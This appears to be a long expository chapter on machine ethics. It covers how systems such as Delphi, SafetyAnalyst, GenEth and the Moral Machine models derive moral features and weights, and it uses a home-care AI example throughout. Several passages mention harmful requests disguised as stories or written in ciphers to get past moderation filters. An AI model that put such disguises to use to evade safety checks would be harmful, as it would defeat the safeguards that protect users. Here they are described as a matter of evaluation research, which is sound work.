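The examples are now out of date. In a later update, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues ran the reworded scenarios through GPT-4, and it got most of them right. It still failed on one that required spatial understanding, treating a spot one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, which is the eye, as safe to poke. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had become better at reasoning about such cases or had simply had more fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples). A feature list would at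 least have made the failure easy to find, since an examiner would see an eye listed with no injury beside it.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Delphi, a much larger verdict-only model. For "helping a friend" it outputs "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it outputs "it's bad". Its training data contains 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated white Americans. Most come from an older collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude. Jiang and colleagues generated more judgements from these rules by turning actions into questions, adding context, and reversing some judgements to make statements that Delphi should reject.

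Human evaluators accepted 92.8 percent of Delphi's answers on new examples, averaged over free-form and yes-or-no questions. GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent after seeing 30 examples. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.5 percent for GPT-4 without any examples. Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on 1.4 million items from the same collection and so had learned its style. When Delphi had to classify actions as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, it got only 80.4 percent right. Most of those errors confused good with discretionary, and when Jiang and colleagues merged the two categories, the figure rose to 93.5 percent.

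Some of Delphi's errors were bizarre. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. According to an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, it accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but rejected spending $15 billion. It also called genocide wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs". That verdict doesn't show whether Delphi gave jobs far too much weight or failed to detect the killing because the sentence ended on a positive phrase.

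Jiang and colleagues also gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3 percent of them, and 6.1 percent of those that identified people by their social or economic position. With "should have" in place of "have", it rejected only 0.2 percent overall. Poor people often can't exercise their rights, so some of the rejections may be correct as descriptions of the world but wrong as moral judgments, and a single verdict doesn't separate the two.

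The 2025 version adds an experimental system that splits an action such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and also paraphrases the whole action. Delphi judges each of these. More judgements come from ten rules, including one against killing, by the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, whose work also lies behind SafetyAnalyst's list of harms. The system then links judgements that ought to agree or that contradict each other, and looks for the final set that breaks the fewest links. If Delphi had approved of the genocide because of the greater good, the other judgements could override that approval. The system provides more detail than a model that gives only a verdict, but it still judges parts of an action rather than identifying harms to particular people.

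### The critics and the replies

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) published the main critique of Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They object that Delphi judges snippets of text instead of situations, with almost no context, and that nobody can know beforehand which context will matter. They also found many judgements that have little to do with morality. For example, Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice.

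Their deeper objection is to averaging people's moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral opinions can't be checked this way, and the majority may share a prejudice, as many Europeans do against Roma people. Talat and colleagues add that a system that issues moral judgements sets norms whatever its makers intend, and that nobody is accountable for its outputs. They conclude that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy", and would prefer machines that are safe without any grasp of ethics, as a seat belt is.

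Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that Delphi describes what people think, much as the World Values Survey does, and that nobody should use it to make decisions. They answer the worry about contradictory opinions by noting that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They take no side on averaging. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can treat the crowd's opinions like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, and someone who doesn't can treat them as the raw material from which people construct a morality.

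The comparison between Delphi and a survey is weak because a survey reports the percentage of respondents who disapprove, while Delphi outputs "it's rude" without showing how people were divided. Visitors to its website evidently took it for more than a survey, and the site had a disclaimer within days.

The objection about the ox is a good one against verdicts but much weaker against features. Whether a patient skipped her pills is a matter of fact, like the ox's weight, and several observers are more likely to get it right than one. The objection does apply to features that involve a judgement, such as "needless" harm to a reputation. The complaint about missing context applies equally to systems that list features, because a model can't list a promise that the description leaves out.

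### How SafetyAnalyst draws up its list

SafetyAnalyst starts from the features and leaves the verdict to the end. Given a request to a chatbot, such as "What instigated the Rwandan genocide of 1994?", Li and colleagues have a language model assume that the chatbot answers helpfully and in detail. The model then works through a fixed series of prompts:

1. List everyone the answer might affect, such as the user, survivors and their families, and historians.
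2. For each of them, list the kinds of harmful action that the answer might involve, from the 16 fixed categories.
3. For each action, list the harmful effects on that person or group.
4. Grade every effect for likelihood (low means under 30 percent and high means over 70), for severity on four levels, and for whether it comes at once or later.
5. Do the same for benefits, describing the beneficial actions freely.

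In this example, the harms to the user include brief distress, which is unlikely and would be minor. The benefits include accurate information, which the user is highly likely to get.

Every branch needs its own prompts, so the number of queries grows quickly. With GPT-4o, analysing one request took 2,981 queries and cost $3.20. Li and colleagues therefore used large models only to produce training data, which consisted of 18.5 million features for 18,901 requests, or nearly a thousand per request. Five models contributed to this "mixture", but Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, analysed 72 percent of the requests, so the data depends heavily on it.

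Li and colleagues then trained two copies of a much smaller Llama model to reproduce the results, one for harms and one for benefits, a method called distillation. The small models need only one query each, but they also omit any effects that the large ones omitted. Some users disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a story. To prepare the models for this, Li and colleagues paired each of 13,838 disguised requests with the harm-benefit tree of its plain version. Finally, a formula with fitted weights adds up the effects, and a total above zero marks the request as unsafe.

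### What the F1 scores measure

Li and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine two things. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of harmful requests that the system flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, and a filter flags 90 requests, 72 of them harmful. Its precision is 0.80 (72 of 90), its sensitivity is 0.72 (72 of 100), and its F1, which combines the two, is 0.76. F1 is low if either precision or sensitivity is low, so a filter can't get a high F1 by flagging only the most blatant cases. F1 doesn't take into account how many harmless requests the filter correctly let through.

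WildGuard is the moderation system that came closest to SafetyAnalyst. It is a verdict-only model that labels requests as harmful or not. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Test set | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
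| WildGuardTest, disguised | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which contains more than half of the requests. WildGuard scores higher on four of the six sets, and if each set counted equally, it would average 87.0 to SafetyAnalyst's 86.6. WildGuard scored lower on SORRY-Bench partly because it failed on some requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. GPT-4's small advantage over SafetyAnalyst on SORRY-Bench came from requests written in simple ciphers, which only GPT-4 could detect.

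More seriously, only WildGuardTest contains harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On the other sets every flag is correct, so precision is always perfect, and a filter that blocked everything would get an F1 of 100. About nine-tenths of the requests behind the average of 81.2 therefore can't be used to measure false alarms. On SORRY-Bench, an F1 of 75.4 means SafetyAnalyst caught about 60 percent of the harmful requests, compared with about 41 percent for WildGuard.

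SafetyAnalyst takes 6.12 seconds per request and WildGuard takes 0.22, though SafetyAnalyst takes half as long if its two small models run in parallel. The extra time is a serious drawback for a chatbot with millions of users but a trivial one for a home-care AI deciding whether to call a doctor. All of these systems date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since, so we can't tell from the scores which approach would do better with current models. The scores do show that a system can decide from an explicit list of features and still be about as accurate as systems of the same period that give only a verdict.

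### Good verdicts from doubtful features

A good verdict does not mean that the features behind it are right. Li and colleagues asked 126 people recruited online to check samples of the features. For each one, the annotators said whether it was plausible that this person or group would be affected, and in this way, and whether the grades were reasonable. The table gives the percentage of ratings in favour, leaving out "unsure":

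| Feature | SafetyAnalyst's small models | The five large models |
|---|---|---|
| Person or group affected | 76.5 | 67.7–76.1 |
| Harmful effect | 54.4 | 55.0–72.1 |
| Severity of harm | 70.0 | 68.4–82.1 |
| Likelihood of harm | 73.4 | 67.7–79.9 |
| Timing of harm | 76.5 | 74.7–80.6 |
| Beneficial effect | 56.1 | 49.3–65.5 |
| Extent of benefit | 59.8 | 57.1–68.4 |
| Likelihood of benefit | 65.9 | 59.9–78.1 |
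| Timing of benefit | 74.2 | 67.0–79.4 |

Li and colleagues call this broad agreement, but it is not very broad for the effects themselves. The annotators found nearly half of the harmful effects implausible, even though "somewhat plausible" counted as agreement. One survey item shows why. A user asks for a Chinese translation of a sentence about the duties of platform companies, and the listed harm is institutional harm to investors in those companies.

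The small models produce many such items. Multiplying their averages gives about 210 harmful effects for a harmful request and about 90 for a harmless one, so the total can separate the two groups even if many individual entries are wrong. That is good enough for a moderation filter, but not for a value calculus choosing between two close options, because a few false entries could decide the result.

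Li and colleagues also tested how much the verdicts depend on each kind of grade by randomly shuffling those grades among the effects. On the plain WildGuardTest requests, shuffling the likelihoods cut F1 from 90.9 to 82.0, but shuffling the severities cut it only to 90.7. The verdicts hardly depended on severity, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the severity grades are good.

A system can reach the correct verdict even when its grades are wrong. SafetyAnalyst rates a request to explain how phishing scams work as barely safe, which matches the label. But it gives the most weight to the harm that people at risk of scams will lose social standing, which it grades as highly likely. It grades their loss of money as only moderately likely and gives it a third as much weight. Most people would expect a phishing victim to lose money first.

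The survey could only catch false alarms, because annotators judged the items already on the list and weren't asked what was missing. Li and colleagues give an example of a missed harm from HarmBench. In response to a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, SafetyAnalyst listed no physical harm to the babies. Honey can give infants botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning, but nothing in the request indicates this, so identifying the harm requires prior knowledge of the risk.

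### Naming values, and labelling what a player does

Value Kaleidoscope avoids much of the forecasting. Sorensen and colleagues trained its model on GPT-4's output for four tasks: naming a value, right or duty that bears on a situation, judging whether a given one is relevant, deciding whether it supports or opposes the action, and explaining why. In "gambling with my boss", for example, personal enjoyment supports the action, while professionalism and financial well-being oppose it. To build a full list, the system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance, and then removes repeats.

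All three annotators approved 91 percent of GPT-4's entries, and all three accepted the direction for 87 percent. When people compared complete lists, they preferred those from the three largest versions of the trained system to GPT-4's, for both accuracy and coverage. These figures look far better than SafetyAnalyst's, but the question was easier. Nearly everyone can agree that honesty counts against lying to a friend, but saying that the friend will probably find out and be hurt for months requires a forecast.

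The system's training examples also made relevance easier to judge. The irrelevant values came from other situations, so the system was trained on contrasts such as honesty (relevant) and economic well-being (irrelevant) for a white lie. It had less training on values that almost apply, which produce convincing false alarms.

Text games let researchers label actions along with their consequences. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for deception, physical harm, the pursuit of power and similar behaviour, and Pan and colleagues found its labels more accurate than those of human annotators. Because each label belongs to a particular scene, researchers can add up the harm an AI player does over a whole game, which is more useful for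 weighing harms and benefits than a verdict on one sentence. But the game's author has already written what happens after each choice, so the labelling model doesn't have to predict it.

### From text to cameras and logs

In all of these systems, someone describes the situation in words before the model receives it. Whoever writes "she asked him not to tell her doctor" has already noticed the request and judged it worth mentioning. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) notes that imitating human morals may be easier in text than in action. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading them than when acting them out in virtual reality. Hendrycks and colleagues left images, and decisions that unfold over time, to later work.

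A system in a home has to recognise events from its sensors and then work out which of them matter morally. Errors at the two stages compound. If it recognises 90 percent of relevant events and puts 90 percent of those in the right category, it gets 81 percent right overall.

Each source of data leaves some things out. Video shows what people do but seldom why. An electronic pill dispenser records exactly when its lid opened, but a missed dose and a flat battery leave the same gap in the record. An AI that acts through software has a complete log of its commands, but the log might show that it deleted a file without showing that the file was the only copy of a patient's notes.

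The home-care case shows what such a system would have to produce. Suppose the AI has the dispenser's log, a transcript of its talks with the patient, her pharmacy record, and video from the hall. A careful person with the same material might write this list:

| Feature | Evidence | If the AI tells the doctor | If it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from missed doses | four unopened compartments this week | small chance | larger chance |
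| Breach of confidence | her request in the transcript | certain | none |
| Dizziness from the tablets | her complaint in the transcript | the doctor may change the drug | returns whenever she takes them |
| Loss of trust in the AI | a forecast, with no direct evidence | she may hide missed doses | none |
| Danger of stopping suddenly | the drug's name in the pharmacy record | the doctor can deal with it | lasts while she skips doses |

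The system would be most likely to miss the last row. Suddenly stopping some heart medicines, including beta blockers, can cause chest pain or even a heart attack. As with the honey, the only evidence is a name, which the system has to connect with the danger. In the original calculation, the expected harm was 3.0 for staying silent and 3.5 for telling the doctor. If the danger of stopping suddenly raises the chance of harm under silence from 0.30 to 0.40, the expected harm of silence rises to 4.0 and the AI should ring the doctor, but an AI that misses the danger would still use 3.0 and stay silent.

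The hall video could cause a false alarm. The patient lowers herself to the floor to stroke her cat, and the system, which has her complaint of dizziness on record, lists a fall. Suppose that her drug is safe to stop, so 0.30 was right after all, and that the false report adds 0.10 to the risk of silence. The total for silence again comes to 4.0, and the AI discloses what she told it in confidence because of a fall that never happened. The developer could make the fall detector stricter, but it would then miss some real falls.

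## Estimating the weights from human judgements

Even with a faultless list of features, a system can't reach a verdict until each feature has a weight. The weights of 10 and 3 in the home-care case were arbitrary. A developer who wants better weights can set them by hand, ask people for them, or infer them from people's choices.

### Where weights can come from

One person with definite views and a set of test cases can set the weights by hand, as Sweeney did. This method suits a short list, or an institution that has to answer for the numbers, such as a hospital with a written policy on confidentiality. It works badly for long lists. Sweeney's 55 entries make 1,485 pairs, and few people have a considered view on how many dead plants equal one bad example.

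Another method is to give people 100 points to divide among the features. Someone who gives health 77 points and confidence 23 weights health about 3.3 times as heavily as confidence, as in the home-care case. Each person's answer provides a complete set of weights, so a dozen respondents can produce a rough first estimate. A language model can also divide the points in seconds, but its answer reflects its training, not the views of any group the developer could name.

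Questions of this kind have to state exact amounts. "Harm to health" makes one person think of a headache and another of a stroke, and both might give it 77 points while disagreeing completely. Respondents also tend to spread their points too evenly, and to give a concern more points in total when the list splits it into several entries. A list with overlapping entries therefore distorts the weights as well as the sums.

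Most people find it easier to choose between two concrete options than to put a number on confidentiality. If enough people choose, a developer can infer the weights from the percentage who picked each option. This method needs far more answers than asking people to divide points, and the cases must vary the features separately. It suits a developer with hundreds of respondents or a record of past decisions.

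### The choice model, fitted by hand

Suppose that a person deciding between options A and B adds up the weighted features of each, as a value calculus does, but makes a random error each time. Let x_A be the list of feature amounts under option A, with harms as negative numbers, and let w be the list of weights. Then w · x_A means "multiply each amount by its weight and add". The person chooses A if

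w · x_A + error_A > w · x_B + error_B

The errors cover slips, misreadings and anything about the case that the features leave out. If they follow a curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, and the chance of choosing A is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(w · (x_A − x_B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, and large differences give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Turning the formula round gives the version for fitting by hand:

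ln(P / (1 − P)) = w · (x_A − x_B)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. Each percentage from a survey therefore becomes a simple equation in the weights. Here are three questions about whether to avert one unit of harm to health:

| Price of averting the harm | Share who avert it | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 88% | 2 | w_health = 2 |
| one breach of confidence | 73% | 1 | w_health − w_confidence = 1 |
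| two breaches of confidence | predicted: 50% | 0 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

The first answer gives health a weight of 2, and the second then gives confidence a weight of 1. Two answers will almost always yield two weights, whether or not people decide by adding things up, so only the third question tests the model. If 65 percent still averted the harm when doing so took two breaches, the log-odds would be 0.6 instead of 0. The second breach would then lower the log-odds by only about 0.4, and the developer could no longer count every breach equally.

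These weights have a ratio of 2, lower than the 3.3 in the home-care case, so the AI would still keep quiet. The weighted harm is 2 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.1 for telling the doctor and 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 for keeping quiet. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that about 62 percent of people would keep quiet, provided they treat a 25-point drop in risk as a quarter of a harm.

A value calculus uses only the ratio between weights, but the choice model also uses their size. If people were more consistent and the weights came out at 4 and 2, the best option would be the same in every case, but 98 percent of people would avert the harm when doing so required no trade-off, instead of 88 percent. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. With 100 people answering each of the first two questions, the weight for confidence could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75.

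With more features and thousands of answers, software estimates the weights. It starts with guessed weights, predicts each choice, and changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the difference between the options in that feature. If the model predicts that 60 percent of people will accept one breach of confidence to avert the harm, and 73 percent do, the software raises the weight of health and lowers the weight of confidence.

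### Learning a rule instead of weights: MedEthEx and GenEth

The choice model assumes that features trade off at fixed rates, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen doubted. They built MedEthEx, a program that learns rules instead, for a single kind of medical dilemma: a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter in this dilemma, which are respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Anderson and colleagues found that these duties could combine in 18 ways, and that four cases judged by experts were enough for the program to learn a rule covering the rest. The rule was to challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great deal of good. A fully autonomous refusal therefore stands however much harm follows, whereas in a weighted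 sum enough harm would override it.

GenEth, the more general successor, learns such rules for any kind of dilemma with two options. An ethicist rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, in whole numbers. GenEth subtracts the ratings of the worse action from those of the better one, and these differences are all it records about the case. *GENETH* gives six examples in which a car must decide whether to take control from its driver:

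| Situation | Better action | Avoids collision | Keeps lane | Respects driver's autonomy | Keeps speed limit | Prevents injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts between lanes on an empty road | take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
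| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each case also supplies its mirror image, with the signs reversed, as an example of a wrong preference. GenEth starts with a rule so loose that it accepts everything, then raises the minimum for each duty until the rule rejects all the mirror images. If this also shuts out a correct case, GenEth adds an alternative clause to let it back in. From the six cases it learned to prefer an action if, compared with the other, at least one of these holds:

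- it does better at keeping the lane;
- it does better at avoiding a collision;
- it does better at preventing injury;
- it does better at keeping the speed limit, and at most 1 worse at preventing injury;
- it is at most 1 worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and injury.

If an ethicist judges two cases differently although their features have the same numbers, GenEth flags the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to add a missing feature or use a finer scale. It can also explain a decision by naming the clause that settled it and the case that the clause came from.

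Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson say they had earlier proved that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. That may be true for the medical dilemma, but fixed weights are enough for these six cases. Weights of 2 for lane and injury and 1 for everything else give the better action a positive total in all six.

The learned rule does worse than those weights on a seventh case. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control to hold the lane scores +2 on lane, −2 on autonomy and −2 on injury. Taking control is therefore preferable under the first clause. When the comparison is reversed, leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third clause, so the rule recommends both actions. The weighted total for taking control is 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so with the weights the car leaves the driver alone. The Andersons expect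 more cases to refine the rule, and a case like this would require GenEth to add a minimum for injury to the first clause.

To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases, so the test showed more about whether other ethicists shared the original judgements than about whether the rules extended to new cases. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object that nobody can tell whether experts' intuitions match valid principles without already knowing those principles.

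### Weights for each person and for the group

GenEth depends on agreement among experts. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates separate weights for each person. Its data come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

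A dilemma can include any of 20 characters, as well as facts such as whether the pedestrians are crossing on red. Kim and colleagues translate these into 18 more general features, so that a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of the characters it saves. The chance that the person chooses to swerve is the sigmoid of the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, as in the choice model.

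One session has only 13 dilemmas, too few to fix 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a variation on those of a group, such as a country:

weights of person i ~ Normal(group average, group spread)

The model estimates the averages, the spread and every individual's weights together. A person who has given few answers gets weights close to the group average, and more answers pull the estimate towards what that person's own choices imply. Suppose the average weight for confidence in a group is 1, with a variance of 0.25, while one member's few answers alone would suggest 3, with a variance of 1. The model trusts each figure in inverse proportion to its variance, so the group's figure counts four times as much:

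(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4

The group spread also includes how the weights vary together. If people who give infants a high weight usually do the same for pregnant women, a person's answer about infants also shifts the estimate of their weight for pregnancy, even if they never saw a pregnant character.

Kim and colleagues tested this on samples of 4 to 128 people, fitting the model to eight answers from each person and predicting the other five. The full model's accuracy rose as the sample grew. Accuracy did not rise for a version that gave everyone separate weights without a group, because one person's answers had no effect on the estimates for anyone else. A version that gave everyone the same weights also did worse than the full model.

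Response times offer a separate check on the model, because it was not fitted to them. In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, people decided faster when the model's predicted chance of swerving was far from 50 percent, as one would expect if the cases it put near 50 percent were hard choices.

Pulling estimates towards the group average makes a home-care AI treat a patient who cares unusually strongly about privacy as almost average until she has made several choices that show otherwise. By then, the AI may have rung her doctor. The developer could reduce this risk by asking her directly about confidentiality on the first day.

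A plain sum of 18 features can also miss the effects of combinations. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a way to find them. Researchers train a neural network, which can learn combinations by itself, on the same Moral Machine data as the choice model. They then look for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ and add features to explain the differences. Adding six features, including humans against animals and old against young, raised the choice model's accuracy to 77.1 percent, almost matching the network's. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) applies a similar method to 15.2 million dilemmas, with models that can include a penalty for crossing illegally as well as a value for each person's life. A home-care developer could likewise list "breach of confidence, patient confused" and "breach of confidence, patient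 of sound mind" as separate features and still calculate the total as a weighted sum.

The choice of features affects how quickly a system learns as well as how well it predicts. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) trained simulated agents to learn people's ratings of actions by trial and error. Agents learned faster, and took fewer harmful actions while learning, when the actions they treated as similar were the ones people consider similar.

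### SafetyAnalyst's 28 parameters

SafetyAnalyst fits its weights to labels on single requests instead of choices between two options. Once it has a harm-benefit tree, it scores the request with one formula:

H = sum over all listed effects of (γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy)

"Extent" means severity, γ holds discounts, benefits enter with a minus sign, and a total above zero means "unsafe". The formula has 28 parameters:

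- 16 weights for the categories of harmful action;
- 2 for the likelihood of a harm and 3 for its severity, with the top grade of each fixed at 1;
- 5 for the likelihood and extent of benefits;
- 2 discounts, one for delayed effects and one for benefits.

Li and colleagues fitted all of these to 500 requests, half labelled harmful and half harmless, from a synthetic dataset called WildJailbreak. The method is close to the choice model with option B's score fixed at zero. For a harmful request, the fitting procedure minimises −log(sigmoid(H)), which pushes H up. For a harmless request, the sign of H has to be reversed, since otherwise every score would rise. All parameters must stay between 0 and 1. On 300 further requests from the same dataset, the fitted formula reached an F1 of 88.8.

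Defamation got the highest weight of the 16 categories, followed by harm to children, self-harm, political uses and crime. This ranking reflects what separated harmful requests from harmless ones in 500 labels, and may not match what people consider worst. Unlikely effects and minor harms got weights near zero, and the three higher grades of severity got equal weights. A death therefore adds no more to the score than a "significant" harm of the same category, likelihood and timing, even if the system grades the death as more severe.

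Li and colleagues put the importance of a benefit at 7.59 percent of the importance of a harm. Taken literally, this figure means it would take about 13 benefits to cancel one harm of equal grade. They suggest that whoever labelled WildJailbreak paid too little attention to the benefits of a helpful answer.

The request about phishing scams, which SafetyAnalyst rated barely safe, illustrates the formula. Its three largest harms score 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07, and its three largest benefits score −0.13 each. These six scores add up to −0.04, and the smaller ones bring the total to −0.05. The harm that scores 0.21 has a high likelihood and the other two have a medium one, so a medium likelihood counts about a third as much as a high one. The benefit scores are harder to reconcile with the 7.59 percent figure. If that were the discount on each benefit, and no other parameter exceeded 1, no benefit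 could score more than 0.076 in size. The percentage must measure something else, or the example must use different weights.

An operator can adjust the weights after the fit. If a service for vulnerable people cut the weight of benefits by a fifth, the phishing request's score would rise above zero and the request would become unsafe, as would other borderline requests whose safety depended on their benefits. Li and colleagues also suggest that a business could raise the weight of financial loss, but it would first have to add a parameter, because kinds of effect have no weights of their own.

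### Learning what a value means along with its weight

The methods so far fix the meaning of each feature before fitting the weights. This is reasonable for "breach of confidence" but less so for a broad value such as comfort or dignity, because people may agree that it matters without having a formula for it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) learn the meanings and the weights together from 3,492 choices that 388 travellers in Switzerland made between pairs of train journeys. They assumed that the travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort.

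The algorithm needs two sorts of data: which journey each traveller chose, and which journey in a pair does better on each value. It then works like this:

1. Three small neural networks score every journey, one for each value. They see its duration, its price, the number of changes and the interval between trains.
2. Each group of travellers has three weights that add up to 1. The group's score for a journey is the weighted sum of the three value scores.
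3. The algorithm assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best explain that traveller's choices.
4. It adjusts the networks and the weights together, so that they agree better with both sorts of data and the groups stay distinct.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4. Now and then it adds or removes a group, or changes some numbers at random, in case it has settled on a poor solution.

In step 4, the algorithm could make the choices easy to explain by changing what "saving money" means. To prevent this, it attaches a penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier, to errors about each value. The penalty grows whenever a network does worse on the value comparisons than the best result so far, so getting the meanings right takes priority over explaining the choices.

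With a single group, the learned weights reproduced 80.7 percent of choices and put almost everything on comfort. Three groups reproduced 84.5 percent:

| Average size of group | Time | Money | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 travellers | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 travellers | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 travellers | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet 23 percent of the group that cared most about time were on business, compared with 9 percent of all travellers. Shoppers were twice as common in the group that cared about money as in the whole sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between people.

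The evidence for the meanings is weaker, because no traveller said which journeys were comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated those comparisons with a rule that a journey is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 percent of cases where the two conflicted, the rule didn't constrain how the network scored comfort. The researchers suspect that this freedom is why comfort received all the weight when there was only one group. When a value is loosely defined, the network can fit its meaning to whatever explains the choices and then give that value the weight. If a home-care developer left "dignity" this loosely defined, the network might learn that dignity is whatever the nurses chose. The best protection is to collect comparisons for the cases in which the parts of a value conflict.

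Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the two tasks in sequence for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. They first learn each value from graded comparisons. A plain comparison shows that one course of action is safer than another, but a weighted sum also requires the size of the difference. Under the same sigmoid as before, a grade of 0.5 means that the two scores are equal, and a grade of 0.88 means that they differ by 2. They prove that enough linked comparisons determine the scores of the options compared, except for an added constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

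Inverse reinforcement learning then estimates the weights by working backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these frequencies with the observed ones and corrects the weights. For example, if real firefighters evacuate buildings more often than the simulated ones, the algorithm raises the weight on saving lives.

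In a simulated fire where firefighters weighed two values, professionalism and saving lives at any cost, the method estimated the true weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601. This was an easy test, because the simulated firefighters decided exactly as the model assumes and the algorithm had their full decision policies instead of a sample of their actions. On a simulated road network, the method reproduced the drivers' routes but did not always recover their weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to whole societies, with a shared meaning for each value and different weights for different groups.

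A home-care developer could apply inverse reinforcement learning to records of when experienced nurses called the doctor, waited, or asked the patient again. The records would also have to show what each nurse knew at the time. Otherwise, a nurse who kept quiet because she hadn't noticed the missed doses would look like one who put confidentiality above health.

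## Checking whether the fitted weights can be trusted

Fitting software produces a weight for every feature, even when the data contain too little information to determine it. Before a home-care AI uses such weights to decide whether to call a doctor, its developer needs to know whether other weights would fit people's answers equally well, and whether the same people would give the same answers a week later. Those answers might not follow any consistent ranking. Even if the weights are good, adding up the weighted features may be the wrong way to combine them.

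### Features that always occur together

Weights are identifiable if the data can single out one set of them. Suppose that in a developer's data, harm to health and breach of confidence always occur together, one unit of each, and 95 percent of people avoid the option that brings both. The log-odds are 3, so the only equation is w_health + w_confidence = 3, and it has endless solutions. Here are three:

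| Weights for health and confidence | Predicted share who avoid both together | Predicted share who avert the harm at the price of one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1 and 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 and 0 | 95% | 95% |

All three fit the data perfectly but give different answers to the only question the AI will face. Another million answers of the same kind would not help. The software still reports one solution, which depends on its starting point or on a built-in bias toward small weights. A developer can check for this problem by refitting from several starting points and seeing whether the weights change while the fit stays the same.

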